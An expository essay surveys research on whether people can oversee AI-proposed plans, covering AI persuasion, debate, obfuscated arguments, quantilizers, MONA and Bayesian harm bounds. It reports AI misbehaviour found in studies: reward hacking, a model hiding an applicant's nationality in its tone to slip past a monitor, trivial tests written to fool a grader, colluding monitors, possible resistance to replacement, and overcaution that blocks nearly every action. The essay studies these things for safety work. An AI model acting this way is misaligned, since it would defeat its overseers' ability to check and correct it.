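An AI system that submits a plan will usually explain why the plan is good. The explanation helps an overseer if it draws her attention to the right facts, but it can also persuade her that a bad plan is good.

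*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled humans persuade people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight paid hours each. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

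AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Inaccurate claims were associated with changes in opinion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. An overseer who is impressed by a plan's 30-page justification should therefore ask how many of its claims anyone has checked.

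She could also insist on a short justification. In the experiment, this removed AI's advantage, but participants felt they had learned less, so she might lose information she needs. Waiting before she decides might help a little. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but few plans can be delayed that long.

Opinions about public policy differ from judgments about whether pipes will corrode. The participants had no duty to find flaws and couldn't test a proposal, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A system that proposes a cooling plan may not be told to persuade anyone, but it could learn to write persuasively if its training rewarded approval.

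### Judges who already know the problem

People have judged AI work more successfully when they had already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model and a separate allowance of computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, which an author of each original paper then reviewed.

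Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways to detect a problem from a model's internal workings, found they failed, and concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". He had worked on the problem himself, so he knew how much the agent had left untried.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the papers were bad and hard to read. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Two bad papers can't show how often such experts would approve a well-disguised bad paper. Reviewers who haven't worked on the exact question are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that NeurIPS would reject about half of the papers it accepts if it repeated its review process.

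An organisation could imitate this approach by having its engineers spend a month on the cooling problem before they read the AI system's plan. They would probably then ask much better questions about it. But this would use a lot of the time the system was meant to save, and it would help less if the plan relied on ideas the engineers had never considered.

Predicting what the agents would do was harder than judging what they had done. Before seeing any results, twelve of the researchers' collaborators made forecasts, and ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, whereas the agents got past all but one obstacle by themselves. More generally, AI agents in 2026 took actions during tests that the test designers had not foreseen.

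### From ten-minute tasks to ten-year plans

The error rates from these experiments don't apply directly to a major plan. An evaluator with three minutes to judge a long passage has to guess a good deal. The cooling operator could take weeks, consult specialists and send the plan back with questions. Wen and colleagues' answer key is evidence that this helps. For the reading task, it came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For the programs, people without a time limit had written an average of 34 tests each, many more than the evaluators managed in ten minutes.

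The results on rare targets probably apply best to long streams of small approvals, such as an agent's requests to run commands, where attention drifts and almost every request is harmless. An overseer who carefully reads a single five-year plan should worry more about persuasive explanations and harms she doesn't know to look for.

However, there is reason to expect an overseer to do worse than the people in these experiments, because the researchers could use only cancers that somebody had confirmed and bugs that a test can expose. Their error rates therefore understate how often people miss harms that are harder to recognise, as would those of any study limited to recognisable harms.

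Extra time may not help with those. If the operator spends another week rechecking the server temperatures, she will probably feel more confident in the plan without learning any more about the river.

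## Can AI assistance let people judge plans they could not judge alone?

The cooling operator missed the algal bloom because she didn't think to ask about the river. A second AI system might point out the danger to the river, and she could then call an ecologist to confirm it or rule it out. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided, and most of them use AI for part of the judging.

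### Rewarding the discovery of flaws

The simplest method is critique, in which one model proposes the cooling plan and another model, or a copy of the same one, looks for flaws in it. In training, the critic earns a reward whenever the operator accepts that a flaw is real. She no longer has to find the flaws herself, but she must still decide whether the critic is right and whether the harm is bad enough to reject the plan. Because the critic is rewarded for convincing her, it may also learn to invent flaws.

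In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the planner can answer the critic. Two models of similar ability argue in front of the operator, and one's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the critic claims that the plan would warm the river by four degrees in August. The planner replies that the warming would be one degree, because the river carries 20 cubic metres a second. The critic answers that 20 is the yearly average and the August flow is only five. The operator can look up the August flow. If it is five, the critic wins, because a quarter of the water would warm four times as much.

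*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing for a large change to a computer program. The dispute ends with a question about which version of a software library is running, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code. If each round splits the argument in half and the critic picks the half with the error, 20 rounds are enough to find one bad step among a million.

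Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described in the same year, breaks a hard question into easier ones. An operator who wants to know whether the plan is safe asks an assistant several questions, such as what leaves the building and where it goes, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce her combined answer in one step. She uses the new assistant to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method has no contest, so nobody earns a reward specifically for exposing the harm. The river comes up only if she, or an assistant that imitates her, asks where the warm water goes.

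All three methods suit some harms better than others. Somebody has measured the August flow, but a debate about the pipes would end with a claim about how fast a metal corrodes over six years in water nobody has used before. The operator may have no way to check that claim in time.

### One model as planner and supervisor

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI alignment company Conjecture, Christiano described a simple scheme for AI assistance in which the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model, learn from the same data and see the results of the same experiments. The planner earns a reward when a person, helped by the supervisor, expects its plan to turn out well. The person might ask the supervisor how turning on a machine will affect the temperature of a room, and the supervisor might give a 30% chance that the temperature will fall. She then asks further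 questions and compares other possible answers, and the supervisor's reward depends on how accurate she thinks its answer was. Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the beliefs implicit in the planner's choices.

Alfour asked how such a supervisor could judge complex, dangerous plans when it had never seen one carried out. He imagined a supervisor and people who together can foresee a plan's effects up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that ends badly much later, and the supervisor and the people approve it.

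Christiano replied that the story doesn't explain how the planner gained this ability, since the planner hasn't carried out any years-long plans either. If it learned to reason about long periods from experience with short ones, he asked, why couldn't the supervisor do the same, with the same data and much of the same network? Alfour suggested that the planner might learn new methods by acting in the world, for example by trying techniques from the internet until one works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from those attempts too.

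This is a good answer to the worry that the supervisor would be less capable than the planner. It is less convincing about what the supervisor will say, because the supervisor isn't penalized for a wrong answer about the pipes in six years if the person finds it plausible. This is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano said his own research focused on.

They left a second disagreement open. Alfour expected the planner to become part of a larger system by using tools, storing notes or building a successor, until the planner's own beliefs explained little of what the system did. Christiano thought this only moved the problem elsewhere. He argued that building a successor is itself a plan that people and the supervisor can judge, and that Alfour still had to explain why the successor would be so hard to align. But he broadly agreed that training on human feedback and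 inspecting a model's internals would not address the risks Alfour had in mind.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if debaters have unlimited computing power, debate lets a judge with little computing power reach correct verdicts on problems far beyond its own ability. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know there is an error but neither can efficiently find it.

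Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes, in which two AIs debate whether a number is prime. The number is the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the smaller possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. When the critic challenges a range, the debater divides that range into ten again, so the judge never sees the critic point to an actual error.

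A plan could come with an argument like this. Suppose the planner supports the cooling plan with 1,000 claims, arranged as ten groups of ten groups of ten. The critic can tell that one of the claims must be false, because the promised savings are larger than the listed changes could produce. If it has to find that claim by guessing among ten options in each of three rounds, it will succeed in one debate out of 1,000. The planner will win the rest, and training that rewards the winner will teach it to argue this way, even if nobody intends it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

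### Asking the critic for probabilities

Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, gives the critic an easier job. The *prover* still divides its argument into smaller claims, but the critic, called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

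Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while saying that they can't all be true together. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can't gain from an argument with a hidden flaw that it can't find itself, and the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw either.

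Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every claim in its argument and the argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can win on average with a comparable amount of computing. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

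"Comparable" understates the estimator's work when an argument has many parts, because that work grows at least in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the result suits arguments that split into a few pieces at a time.

Stability means that small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In simplified form:

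chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim is wrong

An argument is robust when ρ is small. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it can still hold even if up to a sixth of all the studies are seriously flawed, and ρ is 4. The claim that a 300-step plan is safe can be much more fragile. Suppose exactly one step is harmful and nobody knows which. Each step has only a 1 in 300 chance of being harmful, but the claim that they are all safe is certainly wrong, so ρ is 300.

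This matters because the reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks rapidly as ρ grows. The protocol rejects a true argument that is too unstable. That is safer than accepting a false one, but it may leave an honest planner with no way to get a safe plan approved. The argument would need overlapping support, such as a temperature alarm that would shut off the discharge whichever step had gone wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average and assumes that the person judges the final claim correctly and that training finds the strategies in the proof.

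### Experiments with assisted judges

Early experiments with debate produced mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In the same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found that without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Khan's result is more relevant here because overseers will often know less than the planner. But his debaters could draw on a text that contained the answer, and no text contains the future effects of a plan, such as what will happen to a river.

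*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The researchers used ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

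| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but many people still reached the wrong answer. If an overseer were right 57.6% of the time about both safe and harmful plans, a plan with a 1% risk of harm would still have a risk of about 0.74% after she approved it. If the weighted vote approved it instead, the risk would be about 0.53%. Specialists with more time should do better than members of the public who read at most 600 words.

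A debater can also win without being right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about four detective stories and name the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use more jargon, to include fallacies or to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select rhetoric that works.

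Simpler kinds of assistance have had mixed results too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people did better with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, than on their own, but no better than CriticGPT did alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court cases that the defendant hasn't answered, people with an AI assistant outperformed unaided reviewers by a wider margin than the assistant alone did. Those reviewers had a list of seven requirements to check, whereas the operator's list didn't include the river.

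Debate may be more useful for training a planner than for judging a single plan. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when they added a critic that earned the share of the judge's votes the model lost. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the rewards were based on the correct answers.

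The critic's critiques also needed a length limit. In early runs they grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. An explanation of a harm that builds up over several years and depends on several parts of a plan may not fit.

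Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape detection and the other tries to prevent that. They then used the results to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so a chain of four links that each hold 85% of the time holds only 52% of the time.

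The estimates below are for a total gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, where the scale comes from, that gap gives the stronger player odds of ten to one.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

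Debate leads partly because a judge who picks one of the two sides at random is right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

No judge in these experiments assessed a plan whose real consequences were rare or delayed. The researchers already knew the right answers for the statements, stories and mathematics problems. The backdoor game came closest to rare harm, because the program had to pass its ordinary tests and fail on an input the attacker chose. But Engels and colleagues say that the backdoors were often obvious to humans.

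### Assistants that side with the planner

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving their own views, argued in 2024 that AI monitors wouldn't make a powerful, misaligned system much easier to control. They accept that a monitor could cheaply watch every action, and that a powerful one could foresee long-term strategies. But a monitor capable enough to understand such a system may also be misaligned, and the two could cooperate. AIs debating things that people can't follow could agree to avoid a topic, or stage the entire debate. People could test whether a monitor reports fake invitations to collude, but cautious systems would respond only to signals that people can't recognise. A weaker monitor would be easier to trust, but it would miss a backdoor in an algorithm it didn't understand.

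The best reply is that this argument holds only if both models have goals that people would oppose. In the cooling example, the plan could corrode the pipes without either model having that as a goal. A copy of the planner rewarded for finding flaws would then have no reason to hide the corrosion if it foresees it. Debate also gives models a reason not to cooperate, because each wins by exposing the other. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. Training with debate rewards made models' answers more accurate even when the models were prompted to be misaligned.

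However, a model that follows a bad instruction is different from one that has bad aims of its own and hides them. The 2024 argument already covers the second kind, which could behave well in nearly every debate and cheat only in the few where cheating matters most. The reply therefore works well for side effects that no system intends but is much weaker against deliberate sabotage.

### Do similar models miss the same things?

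Two models can fail together without colluding. If each misses a share m of harmful plans, and c is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two models review the same plans and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful plans will get past both models. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If they always miss the same plans, the second model catches nothing the first missed.

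Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from panels of AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from several different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In these panels, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference.

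The researchers instructed the judges to start with true or false beliefs and also gave members of the mixed panels different personas. The results are therefore better evidence of how copies influence one another than of whether they naturally share blind spots.

Shared blind spots would be a particular problem for Christiano's scheme, which builds the supervisor from the planner's own network so that it can use everything the planner has learned. If nothing in the training data would let that network predict the corrosion, the planner and the supervisor will both miss it. A model from another developer might predict it, but might have less information about this building. The operator could consult both models, and if their predictions about the pipes differed, she would at least know what to ask a chemist.

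## Can plans be restricted so that less foresight is needed?

If neither the operator nor her AI assistants can foresee that the new water chemistry will corrode the pipes, asking better questions won't help. She may still be able to lower the risk by restricting which plans the system can propose, what it learns from, or how much damage it can do before someone stops it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of which reduce the need to foresee particular harms but require her to trust something else.

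### Choosing from plans that people already trust

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

A quantilizer starts with plans from a trusted source, such as experienced cooling engineers. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one of those at random, favoring plans the engineers would write more often.

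This limits expected harm. Suppose the engineers would write plan a with probability P(a), and the plan would do harm c(a), which is never negative. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a combined probability of q, so it picks each of them with probability P(a)/q and never picks the rest. Therefore:

expected harm ≤ sum over all plans of (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the engineers' plans

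If one in a million of the engineers' plans would cause a disaster, then at most one in ten thousand of the plans picked by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one. The rate is that high only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%.

This derivation doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the operator doesn't have to think of the river. With an impact measure, somebody has to choose which effects to record. Taylor also proved that if people know nothing about the harm except its average under the trusted distribution, no other method can achieve a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

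A simpler version draws N plans from the trusted source and takes the best. That plan can be disastrous only if at least one of the N plans is disastrous, so the risk is at most N times that of a single plan from the source. A developer could try this with a language model that imitates engineers, provided the imitation is accurate.

The bound becomes weak if the search is too selective. In the earlier example of selection by score, 0.1% of plans were harmful, and harm raised their scores by two points on average.

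| Share of plans kept | Actual harmful share | Quantilizer's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 43 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 660 | 10.5% | 66% |
| 1 in 18,000 | 42% | None (the formula gives more than 100%) |

A large q is safer, but it also makes the best plans less likely to be chosen. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system that returns a single sample of what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If an engineer would write a particular brilliant plan one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will propose it at most one time in ten million. If scores follow a normal distribution, plans in the top 1% score on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 5.3 for the best of ten million.

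The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted plans are. Good refrigeration engineers in the 1930s often chose chlorofluorocarbons, so a quantilizer that imitated those engineers would often have chosen chlorofluorocarbons too. By the rule of three, an operator would need a record of about three million of her engineers' plans without a disaster to support the claim that at most one in a million is disastrous.

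Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If each plan independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 plans have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Applying q to each step separately can be much riskier than applying it to the whole plan. Suppose a plan has three steps with 100 options each, and only one combination is disastrous. Engineers choosing at random would pick that combination one time in a million. But if each of its three options scores highest for its step, a system that applies q = 0.01 to each step separately will pick it every time. Applying q to the whole plan restores the original bound, but plans for different sites could still interact in ways that the trusted distribution of single plans doesn't cover.

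### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that the right q and trusted distribution are hard to choose. Their own method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, changes what a system learns from.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take actions that lead to high rewards, including rewards that arrive many steps later. It can therefore learn to take an odd early step that increases later rewards, even if no person understands why the step helps. Suppose the cooling system moves a river sensor upstream of its discharge pipe in January, then releases hotter water in July. The savings from releasing hotter water reinforce the decision to move the sensor.

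Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps that are necessary together but not sufficient alone. MONA removes the incentive for it by ignoring later rewards:

ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later

The overseer has to make her estimate without seeing what the step leads to. In the example, she sees no reason why moving the sensor would help with cooling, so the system gets no credit for it, even if she doesn't realise that the move is dangerous.

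Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives a system no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but the system still has an incentive to make its current step look good. Hiring the contractor who dumps coolant is a single step that looks like a bargain, so MONA does not protect against it.

They tested the method in three simple settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A grader checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

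The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back, even though both models had the same source of rewards. However, the researchers had told the models to act like bad programmers, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct answer 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was:

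0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality. The model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its performance.

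The monitor may have had little to do with the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model still used tone rather than mentioning it. The result is better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals than that monitoring causes them.

The last setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box and pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original study's released data and adds new experiments.

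| Training method | Exploited the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a program that already knew how to do the task properly, and no real overseer of a difficult plan could give approval that accurate. Farquhar and colleagues found that much less accurate approval could still work if the agent also learned from rewards a few steps ahead, but the agent cheated again when it looked too far ahead.

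Heath replaced the ideal approval with models that learned to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. The agent did not cheat in the best run, but this is not very reassuring because it usually failed at the task as well. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. So this pilot by a single researcher leaves open whether MONA works with approval that people could realistically provide. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

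### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't restrict a system to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each step, a system that optimises that approval perfectly will earn at least as much reward as the expert. But the system can't learn to value a step whose benefits the overseer doesn't see. In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues think giving up such moves isn't yet worthwhile, and don't recommend MONA for current systems.

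Showing the overseer what happened next could improve her estimates, but the cheating returned when the researchers tried something similar in the loan task. They based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read each rewritten application, and the system learned to influence the copy through its tone. Keeping results out of the approval prevents this, but it also discards evidence that could correct a mistaken forecast. If the operator wrongly believes that the new water chemistry will protect the pipes, MONA will train the system to use it.

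MONA is a strict form of *process-based feedback*, which rates how a system does something as well as, or instead of, what it achieves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes an earlier study by Lightman and others in which rating every step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than rating only the final answer. But rating every step required 800,000 human labels, and most later work tries to avoid that expense.

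One way to do so is to train a model to imitate the ratings. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to exploitation. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead combines a reward for the final answer with a check on each reasoning step, so that a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning gets a smaller reward. This suits problems whose steps a program can check, but a program could check few steps of the cooling plan.

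Farquhar and colleagues also object that mixing the two kinds of reward lets later results influence training, so a system can learn a process that looks good and also exploits the final score. The loan model trained in the ordinary way did this while receiving feedback on both of its steps.

The overseer also has to decide how large each step should be. If she approves the three-year cooling plan as one step, MONA does not prevent harm within that step. Approving each five-minute adjustment would take hundreds of thousands of judgments, most of which she would have to delegate to a model. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable system, there may be no useful step size that meets both conditions.

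### Keeping mistakes small enough to correct

An overseer who can't foresee a harm may still be able to limit how much of it happens before she corrects it. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For example, choosing the fan speed for the next five minutes is usually low-stakes, while releasing a toxic chemical into a river is not.

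His formal version compares a system with an ideal one that always does what people want. It aims for a total loss of no more than about:

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a bad decision costs at most £100 and the system makes ten decisions before it can learn from the first. Ignoring a constant factor, it could lose about £100,000 over 10,000 decisions, an average of £10 per decision. Over a million decisions, it could lose £1 million, but the average would fall to £1 per decision.

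Mistakes in new circumstances are therefore tolerable because continued training will correct them, so nobody has to anticipate every difficult case. But if one decision can cause a disaster, ρ is so large that the formula offers no useful protection.

Christiano proved this for a simplified kind of learning and gives only informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. He also assumes an accurate way to score decisions, and acknowledges that the real consequences may take years to appear. In practice, then, correction works only if:

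time to notice the harm + time to stop it < time until it is irreversible

Suppose warm water from the data centre will kill the river's fish after four weeks. If someone notices the change in the river after two weeks and can turn off the discharge within a day, the fish survive. But if the operator reviews the river data only once a quarter, the fish could die before anyone uses the off switch.

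Chlorofluorocarbons failed this test on a much larger scale. No single refrigerator did noticeable damage. Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons for more than 40 years when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone. Governments later restricted production, but gases already in the air remain there for decades.

*Low stakes alignment* describes a similar danger in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people can't understand what the systems are doing, because things can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". Small steps give an overseer more opportunities to object, but she still needs a way to judge when she should.

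Farquhar and colleagues point out that fixing a system after it misbehaves takes more than noticing the harm. Before the damage becomes serious, designers must also find a change that removes the problem without breaking the system, and they must be able to turn the system off and replace it. These conditions mostly hold today, but a system that runs critical services may be hard to interrupt, and a more capable one might resist replacement.

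The cooling operator could still benefit from small steps, even if she doesn't know that the pipes will corrode. If she tries the new water chemistry at one site, she risks one set of pipes instead of 20. But she would have to wait six years to learn about the leaks, and meanwhile the other sites would miss any savings. If she expands after a successful three-year trial, she loses most of that protection.

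One reader of Christiano's essay later commented that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem mostly solved. That may be true for tasks where people can recognise a bad result, but it is much harder to believe for harms they wouldn't recognise. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate that difficulty.

### Proving a limit on harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes requiring a quantitative safety guarantee before an AI system acts. It argues that developers of sufficiently capable or risky systems should have to demonstrate safety, as builders of critical infrastructure do. The approach has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether a plan could lead to such an outcome, or how likely that is.

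The obvious objection is the one that applied to the Lean proof about server temperatures: the guarantee covers only consequences that the model contains.

Supporters reply that the model can include many competing theories of the world, and the verifier can reject a plan if any reasonably plausible theory predicts too much danger. They can also point out that an unaided overseer relies on a model of the world too, and nobody can inspect the one in her head.

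Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalize this reply in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest risk estimate any member gives, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

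Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method gives each one a starting weight and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Suppose the cooling system ends up with three theories about the new water chemistry:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance of a serious leak |
|---|---|---|
| The pipes are safe | 90% | 0.1% |
| The pipes corrode slowly | 9% | 1% |
| An unusual reaction attacks them | 1% | 40% |

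The weighted average risk is about 0.6%. The cautious method instead ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. This is 1% with α = 5%, which excludes the unusual reaction, and 40% with α = 0.4%, which keeps all three theories.

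Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this estimate at any point in time, as long as:

α < δ × starting weight of the true theory

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. For example, the chance that its weight ever falls below one-twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. If the operator wants 95% confidence and the true theory started with a weight of 10%, α has to be below 0.5%. She would then use the 40% estimate and probably reject the plan.

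An easier version of the bound applies when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. With enough data, this version can use the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted risk. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and Bengio and colleagues consider independence unrealistic.

### When the true theory is missing

Someone still has to include the true theory, because if its starting weight is zero, no positive α meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. So the supporters' reply works for an operator who is unsure which of several corrosion theories is right, but not if the pipes fail because of a reaction that none of the theories allows.

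She could include a vast range of theories, perhaps every theory that a computer program can express. The true theory might then start with a weight of one in a billion, and α would have to be below one in 20 billion for 95% confidence. The method would then keep almost any strange theory that predicted disaster, so it would be safe mainly because it rejected nearly every plan.

Bengio and colleagues found this kind of overcaution even in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten slot-machine levers for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. Over 10,000 games, a very small α kept explosions rare but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little, while a large α allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as the ordinary weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The game was unusually favourable to the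 method, because the true payout rule was always one of the 1,024 possibilities the agent considered.

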